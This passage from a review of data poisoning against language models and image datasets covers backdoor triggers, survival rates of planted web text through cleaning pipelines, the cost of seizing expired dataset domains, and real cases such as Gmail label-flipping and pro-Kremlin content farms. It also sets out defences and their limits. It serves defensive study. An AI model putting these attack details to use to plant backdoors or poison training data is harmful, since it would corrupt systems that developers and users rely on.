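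They tested this on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, with 20% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. One planted behaviour was abusive replies, which four types of trigger produced 49% to 96% of the time before the repair and less than 1% of the time afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 128 examples left five of the eight backdoors working at least 69% of the time. The repair also reduced the share of instructions the larger model followed to between 77% and 81%, compared with 90% after clean training. All four triggers came from earlier papers, so none was an adaptive attack on this defence.

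That method relies on a trigger. Phantom Transfer grew out of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits of another model from text that seems unrelated to them. Several groups have worked on defences against subliminal learning, but rewording the text is unreliable. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that preferences for animals passed between copies of the same model through faithful paraphrases, even when the content contradicted the preference. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that paraphrasing often failed, while a modified training method reduced the transfer and kept most of the intended improvement in arithmetic.

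Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, try to find a hidden trait without knowing what it is. They take several datasets that the suspect model has generated for different tasks, fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on each, and record how its parameters change. For any direction $v$ in the space of parameters, let $c_j(v)$ be how far dataset $j$ moves the model that way. Its inconsistency is

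$$\rho(v) = \frac{\text{variance of } c_j(v) \text{ across datasets}}{(\text{mean of } c_j(v))^2}$$

A useful skill has high inconsistency because it matters more for some tasks than for others, while a trait that affects everything the suspect model writes has low inconsistency because it should appear in each dataset to about the same extent. Egan and colleagues prove that, under these and some further assumptions, they can estimate the trait's direction closely. If the trait's inconsistency is a tenth of any skill's, only about 1% of the estimate, measured by squared length, points in other directions. The defender can exaggerate the change in the estimated direction to see what the model starts to talk about, and then remove that change.

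In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, this method recovered hidden preferences for animals and suppressed them with almost no effect on the tasks. The method requires several datasets from the same source, and the two models must share a starting point. Phantom Transfer works between unrelated models, so this proof doesn't cover it.

### How close the experiments come to real training

In nearly all of this work, the researchers put the poison straight into the training set. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) points out that many developers first score examples for quality and keep only the best, so poison has to survive that selection to have any effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines whether text planted on the web reaches the pretraining set. A count of 250 therefore refers to documents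 that reach the model, and an attacker might have to publish many more.

The pretrained models had at most 13 billion parameters, and those that became agents had at most 4 billion. The leading models are much larger and go through longer and more varied training. Hu and colleagues expect the leading models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack's success was still rising at the largest size they tested. Draganov and colleagues also found that their attack succeeded for more targets as models grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters. Applying either result to the leading models is an extrapolation, and neither experiment included the now common stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which developers concentrate on higher-quality text.

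The planted behaviours were also narrow. Gibberish, a change of language and a fixed command are all easy to describe and score. An attacker might prefer a coding agent that inserts a different, subtle flaw into each program it edits. Hu and colleagues say they have not shown that such a behaviour could survive training as well as a fixed command does.

Experiments with fixed defences also leave out the defender's advantage of acting after the attacker. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender can then inspect the finished model as well as the data.

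## What has been observed in real data pipelines

To succeed outside the laboratory, an attacker has to get poisoned data into a training set and change a model that people use. Good evidence shows that outsiders can get material into training sets and that some have tried. Confirmed harm to a deployed model is much rarer, and several of the best-known cases of "poisoning" probably never altered a training set.

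### How exposed image datasets and Wikipedia were in 2023

Most researchers had assumed that an attacker could alter a training set, and studied the consequences. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption. They examined ten image datasets whose maintainers publish only lists of web addresses, because storing and sharing the pictures themselves would be too expensive or legally risky. Each developer downloads the pictures separately. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy one and put a different picture at the listed address.

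"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that, at 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000, by spending $60 or less on the expired domains that had hosted them. To check whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought a few expired domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a simulation on their own computers, replacing 1,000 of LAION-400M's images made a trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

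Wikipedia had a different weakness because developers train on snapshots of it. A bad edit that is live when a snapshot is made stays in that snapshot, even if a volunteer removes it from the website minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without editing anything, that an attacker could have got changes into 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They thought that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

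The maintainers of six of the ten datasets responded by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the picture changes. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. Staff at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the researchers report no change to the snapshots. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the researchers' paper had no hashes.

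Fingerprint checks also reject pictures that have changed harmlessly. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Websites often resize and recompress pictures, so a developer who enforced the check would lose 1.8 million pictures, probably almost all of them harmless.

### How much planted text survives cleaning

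*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026, tracked text planted on ordinary web pages through crawling and cleaning. It assumes an attacker who can write on other people's web pages, for example in comment sections, but does not know which pages a developer will collect.

The researchers looked for comment sections in about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. In stored copies of these pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones of about 40 words, so nothing appeared on a live website. They then ran the copies through the cleaning steps used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

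| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes general rules, such as those on length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the rules for English text | 40.4% |
| The page passes a classifier that scores quality | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

About 4% of the planted comments reached the end of the pipeline. An attacker who commented on every page that had comments could therefore affect about 0.13% of all the pages crawled. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%.

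The last three stages removed almost 95% of the pages, but not because the filters detected poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and altered pages 5.5%, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. The filters score whole pages, and a short comment hardly affects the score. Rewording the planted comments to suit the filters made no significant difference either. Advertisements never reached the filters, because browsers load the advertiser's text separately from the page. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in the archive and found no such text.

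The researchers estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into training, the number that was enough in experiments by Souly and colleagues. This estimate could be too high or too low. Most of those pages would have no comments, so the attacker would post far fewer comments than the estimate suggests. But more than three-quarters of the comment pages in a separate count seemed to require an account, and some sites block automated posting in ways that a stored copy doesn't show. A 40-word comment is also much shorter than the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used.

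Some developers also have a language model paraphrase web text before training on it. When the researchers tried this, only about 1% of planted gibberish survived, and a trigger survived in about 7% of documents. A plain claim that one company was better than another survived 65% of the time. Propaganda in ordinary prose is therefore more likely to survive paraphrasing than the kind of backdoor Souly and colleagues planted.

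Even when poisoned text gets into the training data, later fine-tuning can remove most of its effect. In one experiment, researchers trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.1% of the text was poisoned to favour one company over a competitor. The largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test cases, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After both had been fine-tuned on clean examples, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Fine-tuning removed less of the effect in the smallest model, where 7.4 of the original 18.6 percentage points remained.

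The 0.1% in that experiment was also a share of tokens, whereas 40-word comments on 0.13% of pages would make up a much smaller share of the text. The study is therefore strong evidence that strangers can get text into a corpus like Dolma 3, but weak evidence that web comments could bias the assistants people use. A backdoor might last longer than a general preference, as it did in Hu and colleagues' agents, but the poisoned text would first have to get through the cleaning.

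### A search that found no attack

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already exploited the weakness they found in image datasets. They looked for websites that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different pictures. In the 2018 dataset, for which they had the original pictures, one site with more than ten images fitted this pattern. Its new owner was a domain name speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

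Researchers found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but it was harder to search than the other dataset they checked. About 183 million of its roughly 400 million images had changed at least slightly within nine months, and the researchers could inspect only a few thousand websites, including the 700 with the most changes. This is stronger evidence than a lack of reports, because they looked for a specific sign of attack. But the search covered only one method and two datasets, and the last download was in 2022.

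### Systems that learn from their users

The clearest evidence of real poisoning attempts comes from spam filtering, where attackers have a financial motive. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages in Gmail as legitimate, hoping the filter would learn to let similar mail through. Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018.

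This was label flipping against a live system, aimed at its training. Bursztein does not report whether any of the attempts shifted the filter. He recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data, comparing each new classifier with the previous one, and testing it on a fixed set of known messages before release. Gmail also combined several classifiers with other evidence, such as the sender's reputation. Nelson and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages, but it was a single classifier without such checks. That may be why their laboratory result looks so much worse.

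Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and two messaging apps in March 2016, is the most famous case but a much less clear one. Within a day it was posting racist and misogynist messages, which Microsoft blamed on a "coordinated attack". CNN (2016) described Tay as picking up new language from the people who talked to it, so users may well have poisoned it. But users could also make it post their own words by telling it to "repeat after me", which requires no learning. The deployed system was clearly harmed, but the reporting doesn't show how much of the harm came from training.

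### Propaganda written for machines

Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. A month earlier, the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, had concluded that the network's main aim was probably to influence AI systems rather than human readers. Ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time when NewsGuard tested them.

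That figure does not show that anyone poisoned a training set. Chatbots often search the web before they answer, so a false article can influence the answer without changing the model. Sadeghi and Blachez themselves wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. Press coverage soon confused the two, and the news site Meduza headlined its account *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

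A peer-reviewed audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. In April 2025 the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for choosing obscure questions, withholding the full list, and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

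According to the audit, chatbots cite Pravda when little else exists on a subject. All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions that few reputable sources had covered. The researchers take this as evidence against deliberate manipulation, which they would expect to appear across many subjects. This inference is weak, because a propagandist who floods the web will have the most influence on subjects nobody else has written about, whether the chatbot learned the articles in training or found them by searching. Deliberately filling such a gap is also manipulation, and the researchers acknowledge that people may create some gaps artificially.

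*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, reports that Common Crawl contained about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier, so the articles were available to developers. To test whether a model had learned propaganda, the investigators gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening of an article and checked whether it could supply the rest. They could not usefully test Pravda this way, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer.

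A major model reproduced, almost word for word, an older article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that advanced a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023. State propaganda had therefore reached the model's training data. But RT published the article openly for human readers, and a model that can complete an article from its first sentence will not necessarily repeat its claims to someone who asks about the subject.

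The investigators could not get the model to reproduce any of the nearly 10,000 pages that Common Crawl had archived from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have been trained on each page too few times to memorise it. Common Crawl saved most articles from a pro-Chinese network called Glassbridge as empty pages, because the articles loaded their text in a way that its software does not read. It did capture the text of press releases on the same sites, and the model could reproduce some of them.

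DFRLab writes that training data "has already been compromised", which is fair if "compromised" means that the data contains propaganda. It also predicts that Pravda's articles will almost certainly skew future models. Each monthly crawl contains roughly two billion items, so 40,000 pages would matter mainly on subjects that few other pages cover.

### Campaigns to sabotage AI

The organisers of Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, have announced that they are trying to poison AI models. They ask website owners to add hidden links that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted data, mainly computer code containing errors. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. An anonymous source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that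 the members work for major American AI companies. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, research on the practicality of poisoning inspired the project.

The campaign is aimed at training, but nobody has shown that it has affected a model. Landymore notes that it was unclear how many website owners would take part and whether companies could easily remove the data. The organisers also want to cause general damage, which is difficult. In Halder and colleagues' experiments, this kind of harm depended on the share of poison in the corpus, so a few hundred documents would not be enough. The web was full of faulty code before the campaign began, so developers already had reasons to filter it.

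The Reddit group r/poisonai has visibly affected AI answers, though apparently not through training. It began in January 2026 and had about 45,000 members by the summer. They post absurd false stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. One story was that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. A website called WKNA49 published it as news, and in June the search engine DuckDuckGo presented it as fact in an AI-written answer (Tom's Guide, *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*).

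That answer cited the WKNA49 article, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). The citation suggests that the answer came from live search. DuckDuckGo said that its system had been "deliberately tricked" and fixed the result. A Reddit spokesperson said in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) that Reddit has taken no action against the group because it considers the posts satire.

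Even so, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, attributes the case to poisoned training data (*DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning*, 2026). The same confusion appears in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, which quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters on a personal website. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Developers do not normally retrain a large model that fast, so the chatbots had almost certainly found the page by searching.

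Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that peptide sellers spammed a Reddit forum to influence AI answers about their products. They aimed to change what chatbots find when they search. If developers later train on the same posts, the spam could become unintentional data poisoning.

### Why so few cases are confirmed

With the possible exception of Tay, none of these cases shows that planted training data harmed a deployed model. This may be partly because successful attacks are hard to detect. Ordinary use does not reveal a backdoor, and an attacker who has planted one has good reason to keep quiet. A careful attacker who used 300 documents would not appear among these cases. The known attempts come largely from people who wanted publicity, such as the organisers of Poison Fountain, or who worked on too large a scale to go unnoticed.

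Companies seldom publish what they find. The attempts on Gmail are public because a Google employee chose to describe them. Leading developers also keep their training data secret, which is partly why DFRLab had to test a model about two generations old. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed practitioners and gives what it describes as the first estimate of incidents that the media had not covered. It concluded that attacks on machine learning were less common than ordinary security incidents. But the survey covered attacks of every kind, not only poisoning, predates the spread of chatbots, and relied on what practitioners had noticed. An earlier study that it cites found that awareness of such attacks was generally low.

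Bad data can look like an attack. Someone who finds faulty code or a false claim in a corpus usually can't tell whether its author was malicious, careless or joking. The 183 million changed images in LAION-400M would have looked alarming if the researchers had not checked who owned the websites. Models also make things up without being poisoned, so a single strange answer is weak evidence of an attack.

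The small number of confirmed cases could mean that attacks are harder in practice than in the laboratory. Much of the evidence fits this. Cleaning removes about 96% of planted comments, later training can weaken the effect of those that remain, and an attacker may wait many months to find out whether the attack worked. Doppelgänger produced thousands of pages with no visible result. Attackers also have easier options, since a false web page can change a chatbot's answers within a day.

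The scarcity of reported attacks could also mean that successful attacks go unnoticed. Gmail's experience supports this reading, because Google, which has a large security staff, looked for poisoning there and regularly found attempts. Few organisations that train models on web data have described a similar search. The TrojAI programme looked for coordinated attacks in public models and found none, but that does not settle the question.

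Whether the lack of confirmed cases is good evidence that attacks are rare or ineffective depends on the attacker's goal. Routine tests would usually catch a successful indiscriminate attack, so such attacks on large models are probably rare or ineffective, although a company that discarded a bad training run might never learn that somebody had caused it. For backdoors, the evidence is much weaker, because few cases would be confirmed even if attackers were succeeding. An attacker has to use a backdoor to gain anything from it, which gives the victim a chance to notice. But the victim would then have to trace one odd response to a few hundred documents among many millions, and rule out an ordinary mistake, a misleading web page and a malicious prompt.

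## What data sanitisation can be relied on for

A developer who might never notice an attack has to decide how far to trust data cleaning before training. Reviews of the research count published papers, and those counts are a poor guide to how often a filter works in practice.

### What the reviews counted

Fendley and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar for papers since 2018 whose title or abstract contained at least one word from each of three lists, covering poisoning, language models and training. They excluded papers on jailbreaks, other attacks made through prompts, and attacks on the software around a model. For each of the 65 remaining papers, they recorded 34 traits, such as how much data the attacker altered and which defences the attack was tested against.

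All 65 papers present attacks, and 35 of them examine whether the attack survives defences. The review is therefore a good guide to what attackers can do, but it is a biased sample of how well defences work, because a researcher whose new attack fails against an existing filter will probably improve the attack before publishing it. The review also covers model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training, so the victim's data filter cannot help.

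These papers tested ONION (2021) more often than any other defence, and nearly all the attacks still worked against it. ONION looks for words in a prompt that make the text less fluent. It can catch a nonsense word in the middle of a sentence, but it is much less useful when the trigger is a grammatical phrase or a style of writing. Because it examines prompts rather than training data, its failures are only indirect evidence about cleaning a corpus. CUBE, which looks for unusual clusters in a model's internal representation, worked well against triggers based on style but did almost nothing against an attack that used several triggers.

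Cinà and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers from a 15-year period, mostly on image classifiers, and matched each defence to the attacks that researchers had tried on it. Researchers had tested only about a sixth of the defences on more than one kind of trigger. The survey lists four papers with attacks designed to break existing defences. Between them, these papers broke eight defences, and all three of the papers on backdoors broke Neural Cleanse. Researchers had not tested most of the survey's more than 70 defences against attacks of this kind.

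Researchers have tested many defences only against older attacks, and many attacks on language models only against older defences. Older methods tend to be easier to beat, so these tests can make a new method look better than it is.

### What filtering does well

Filters are most dependable against bad data that nobody designed to get past them, such as a newsletter that an annotator mislabels or an error page that a crawler saves thousands of times. Similarly, Fendley and colleagues report that in chatbots that learn from conversations, existing safeguards against accidental toxicity left room for deliberate attacks. A method that rewrites toxic language helped against attackers who did not adapt to it.

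Clumsy attacks are also fairly easy to stop. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks and defences (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), reports that sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data than when the attack is stealthy. Defenders also know what to look for once researchers publish an attack. The AI judge that failed against Phantom Transfer had caught every poisoned example in several older attacks.

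Even a filter that an attacker can evade may make the attack weaker or harder to carry out. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* describes a trade-off in which smaller changes to the data are harder to detect but affect the classifier less. In one text attack that Fendley and colleagues cite, poisoning 0.145% of the data was enough for a 90% success rate when the attacker could use wrong labels. When every label had to look correct, the attacker needed 1.5%. In a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples, the attacker would have to poison 1,500 examples instead of 145. A reliable check on labels could therefore stop an attacker with a few fake accounts, though probably not one who can generate and submit examples automatically.

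Filtering is also easy to add to an existing training pipeline. Cinà and colleagues point out that it requires access to the training data, and sometimes a sample of clean data, but no change to the learning algorithm.

### How good a filter would have to be

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers submit 10,000 poisoned documents to a corpus that also contains 100 million clean ones. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To leave only that many, a filter would need a recall (the share of poison it catches) of 97.5%, or 9,750 of the 10,000.

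If the filter also wrongly flags 1% of the clean documents, it discards a million of them. Poison then makes up less than 1% of the flagged documents, so a person checking them would read about 100 for each poisoned one. At a minute each, checking them all would take nearly 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work.

A filter's false alarms are unlikely to be random. A filter that looks for unusual text may remove rare dialects or specialist subjects, which would make the model worse at them, whereas losing a random 1% of the corpus might not matter much. Fendley and colleagues compare routine data curation to poisoning by deletion, because both change what a model learns by removing material.

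The share of poisoned documents a filter must catch depends on how many attackers submit. To let only 250 through, it would need to catch 75% of 1,000 but 99.75% of 100,000. Adding clean data would not reduce the number that get through. With a billion clean documents, the same filter would still miss 250 poisoned ones, and it would also discard ten million clean ones (1%).

The figure of 250 is not a safe limit either. It was enough in one set of experiments where 100 failed, but the researchers tested nothing in between, and a different attack might need fewer. Thresholds like this can fall quickly. Fendley and colleagues report that one attack on training from human feedback had to poison at least 5% of the data, while another succeeded in some cases with 1%.

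Measuring recall is difficult too. Suppose a filter catches all 100 poisoned documents in a test. A filter with a true recall of 97% would do the same about 5% of the time, so the test cannot establish a recall of 97.5% with 95% confidence. Establishing that would take a perfect score on 119 documents, and the result would still apply only to the kind of poison tested. The AI judge flagged at most 6% of the Phantom Transfer examples, and a filter with that recall would leave at least 9,400 of the 10,000 poisoned documents.

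A second filter helps if it catches poisoned documents that the first one misses. Out of 10,000 poisoned documents, two filters that each catch 90% would together miss 100 if their mistakes were unrelated, but 1,000 if they both missed the same ones. An attacker who knows about both filters will try to write documents that pass both. Adding the second filter could also almost double the number of clean documents lost.

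### Records of where data came from

A filter checks a document's contents, which the attacker wrote. The defender can also check records of who supplied the document, when, and whether anyone has changed it since, which are harder to fake.

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* recommends standard security measures: letting only authorised people change the training data, monitoring the system, and keeping a record of who changed what. It also suggests collecting data at varied times and places. For example, if Wikimedia took its snapshots of Wikipedia at unpredictable times, an attacker would find it harder to make a malicious edit just before one.

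A developer can also use such records to limit how much data any one source contributes. With a limit of ten documents per source, an attacker would need 25 sources to supply 250 documents. This would be a serious obstacle if each source were a contractor whose identity the developer had checked, but a minor one if each were a free account.

Records of who supplied the data are also useful after an attack. If an investigation links a backdoor to one contributor, the developer can remove everything that person supplied and retrain the model. Cinà and colleagues describe a forensic tool that identifies poisoned examples in retrospect, which could help make that link.

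Records show where data came from but not whether it is clean, which is their main weakness. A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since somebody computed the hash, but the file may already have been poisoned by then. A digital signature shows who approved the file, but that person may be dishonest or mistaken. Much web data has nobody in a position to approve it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that usually no single organisation controls all the data used to train a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others build on.

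### The dilemma of trusted data

Developers with enough trusted data wouldn't need untrusted data, but most use it because they don't have enough. Trusted data is therefore most useful when a small amount can help check or repair a model trained on a much larger dataset.

A small amount of trusted data is sometimes enough, as it was for repairing CIFAR-10 models in *Pick your Poison*, though ImageNet models needed far more. Small trusted sets are also likely to miss rare kinds of data. If one legitimate email in 1,000 is a shipping notice, there is about a 61% chance that a random sample of 500 contains none. The defender would then have no trusted examples to compare with odd shipping notices in the untrusted mail.

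The defender also needs a good reason to trust the data. Reading every example is not enough, because clean-label poison looks correct to a human reader. Data from a known source, or from before the attacker could have had access, is safer, though it isn't guaranteed to be clean.

### Limiting the influence of each example

At each training step, a developer can limit how much each example changes the model, so that no single one dominates. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* describes the observation this approach relies on, which is that poisoned examples tend to produce larger changes than clean ones.

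Adding random noise to these limited contributions can provide differential privacy, a guarantee that researchers first developed to protect individuals whose records are in a statistical database. Applied to training, it also limits poisoning. Suppose the training method has a privacy parameter $\varepsilon$, where a smaller value means stronger protection, and an attacker changes $k$ examples. For any outcome, such as the model misclassifying a particular message, the strictest form of the guarantee gives

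$$P(\text{outcome with poison}) \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\, P(\text{outcome without poison})$$

The probabilities come from the random noise in training. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, then 20 poisoned examples can multiply the chance of a bad outcome by at most about 7.4, which would raise a 0.1% chance to 0.74%. With 100 poisoned examples the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is useless. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more protection but usually requires more noise, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that differentially private models may be less accurate.

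Limiting each example's contribution without adding noise gives no such guarantee. An attacker may get round the limit by using many examples that each have a small, ordinary-looking effect.

### Checking the finished model and watching it in use

Inspecting a finished model can reveal poison that got past every earlier check, if the poison left a recognisable trace. According to Vassilev and colleagues, most defences against backdoors were designed for image classifiers and fixed-pattern triggers. Some do not carry over to other tasks. Neural Cleanse, for example, needs a model that sorts inputs into classes, and Fendley and colleagues note that code-writing models usually have no classes.

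Inspection may be hopeless in some cases. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues on provably undetectable backdoors. But the attacker in that work controls training, so the result does not show that someone who can only poison data could hide a backdoor equally well.

A developer can also try to repair a model without first finding the backdoor. Two repair methods were effective in all four papers that tested either one, according to the review by Fendley and colleagues. One combines fine-tuning with removing some of the model's parameters. The other mixes the suspect model's parameters with those of the original pretrained model, which the defender must be able to trust. Four papers are a small sample, but researchers presenting an attack have little incentive to report that a defence works. Fine-tuning on clean data alone was less reliable. It removed some backdoors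 completely but did not give full protection in 11 papers the review cites.

Monitoring a model in use is a last chance to prevent harm. It can work if the harmful behaviour is easy to recognise and somebody can stop it in time, as when an agent asks to run a suspicious command. It is much less useful against a slight political bias. Cinà and colleagues rule out detecting indiscriminate attacks by examining the inputs to a finished model, because these attacks cause errors on ordinary inputs.

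Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the harm from bad outputs. For example, an email assistant might need a person's approval before making a payment. The approval step protects the user even if every attempt to find the poison fails, as long as the person notices when something is wrong.

### How to test a defence and report its limits

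A defence should still work when the attacker knows how it operates, and *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* treats secrecy only as an additional protection. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. They say this is difficult and slow, so tests are often not rigorous enough, and defences that look powerful soon fail against new attacks. SPECTRE, for example, failed against the two adaptive attacks on images.

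In a proper adaptive test of a filter, the attacker would know the scoring rule and the threshold and have time to design poison around them. Testers should also report how well less informed attackers did, since a developer may be more likely to face them. If every attack fails, that shows only that those testers could not beat the filter with the time and computing power they had, because only a certificate covers attacks that nobody has tried.

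The table shows how the imaginary email provider might report the limits of its defence. All the figures are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Getting junk mail that contains a trigger into the inbox |
| What the attacker controls | The text and labels of messages sent between fake accounts |
| What the attacker knows | The filter and its threshold, but not other users' mail |
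| Poisoning budget | Up to 200 of 50,000 training messages, or 0.4% |
| Defender's resources | 500 trusted messages |
| Tests | Three published attacks and one adaptive attack, with ten training runs each |
| Worst result | The trigger worked on 12% of junk messages |
| Cost | Accuracy on ordinary mail fell from 98% to 97% |
| Not tested | Larger budgets, or attackers who can read other users' mail |

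The budget should appear both as a number and as a share, because some attacks depend on one and some on the other. Reporting the worst result is safer than reporting the average, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. Vassilev and colleagues also recommend measuring accuracy and resistance to attack together, since improving one may reduce the other.

### What official guidance and the law require

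In the NIST taxonomy, which is voluntary guidance, Vassilev and colleagues concede that finding poison in a large training corpus "may be very difficult" and call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. They cite a proof by Jagielski and colleagues that defence is impossible against some attacks on a particular group of inputs. But they think testing a system against attacks before release can still block many of them and make success too difficult for some attackers. They leave each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

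In May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and their foreign partners issued joint guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025). It recommends controls for four phases of an AI system's life, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). The guidance is voluntary. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, only "encouraged" defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

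The guidance covers three risks: weaknesses in the data supply chain, poisoned data, and data drift (changes over time in the data a system receives). Drift complicates filtering because a filter based on last year's clean email may flag genuine messages about this year's events. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), one of the agencies behind the guidance, describes its recommendations as ways to "mitigate" the risks, a more modest aim than eliminating them.

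Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. The article does not require complete protection or prescribe a filter or level of recall, so a defence with known limits could satisfy it if the protection suited the risk.

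It is hard to tell how well the leading AI laboratories protect their training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that few developers of foundation models publish key details about their data sources. Organisations that build on these models therefore usually can't check how the data was cleaned. They have to rely more on testing the finished model and limiting what it can do.
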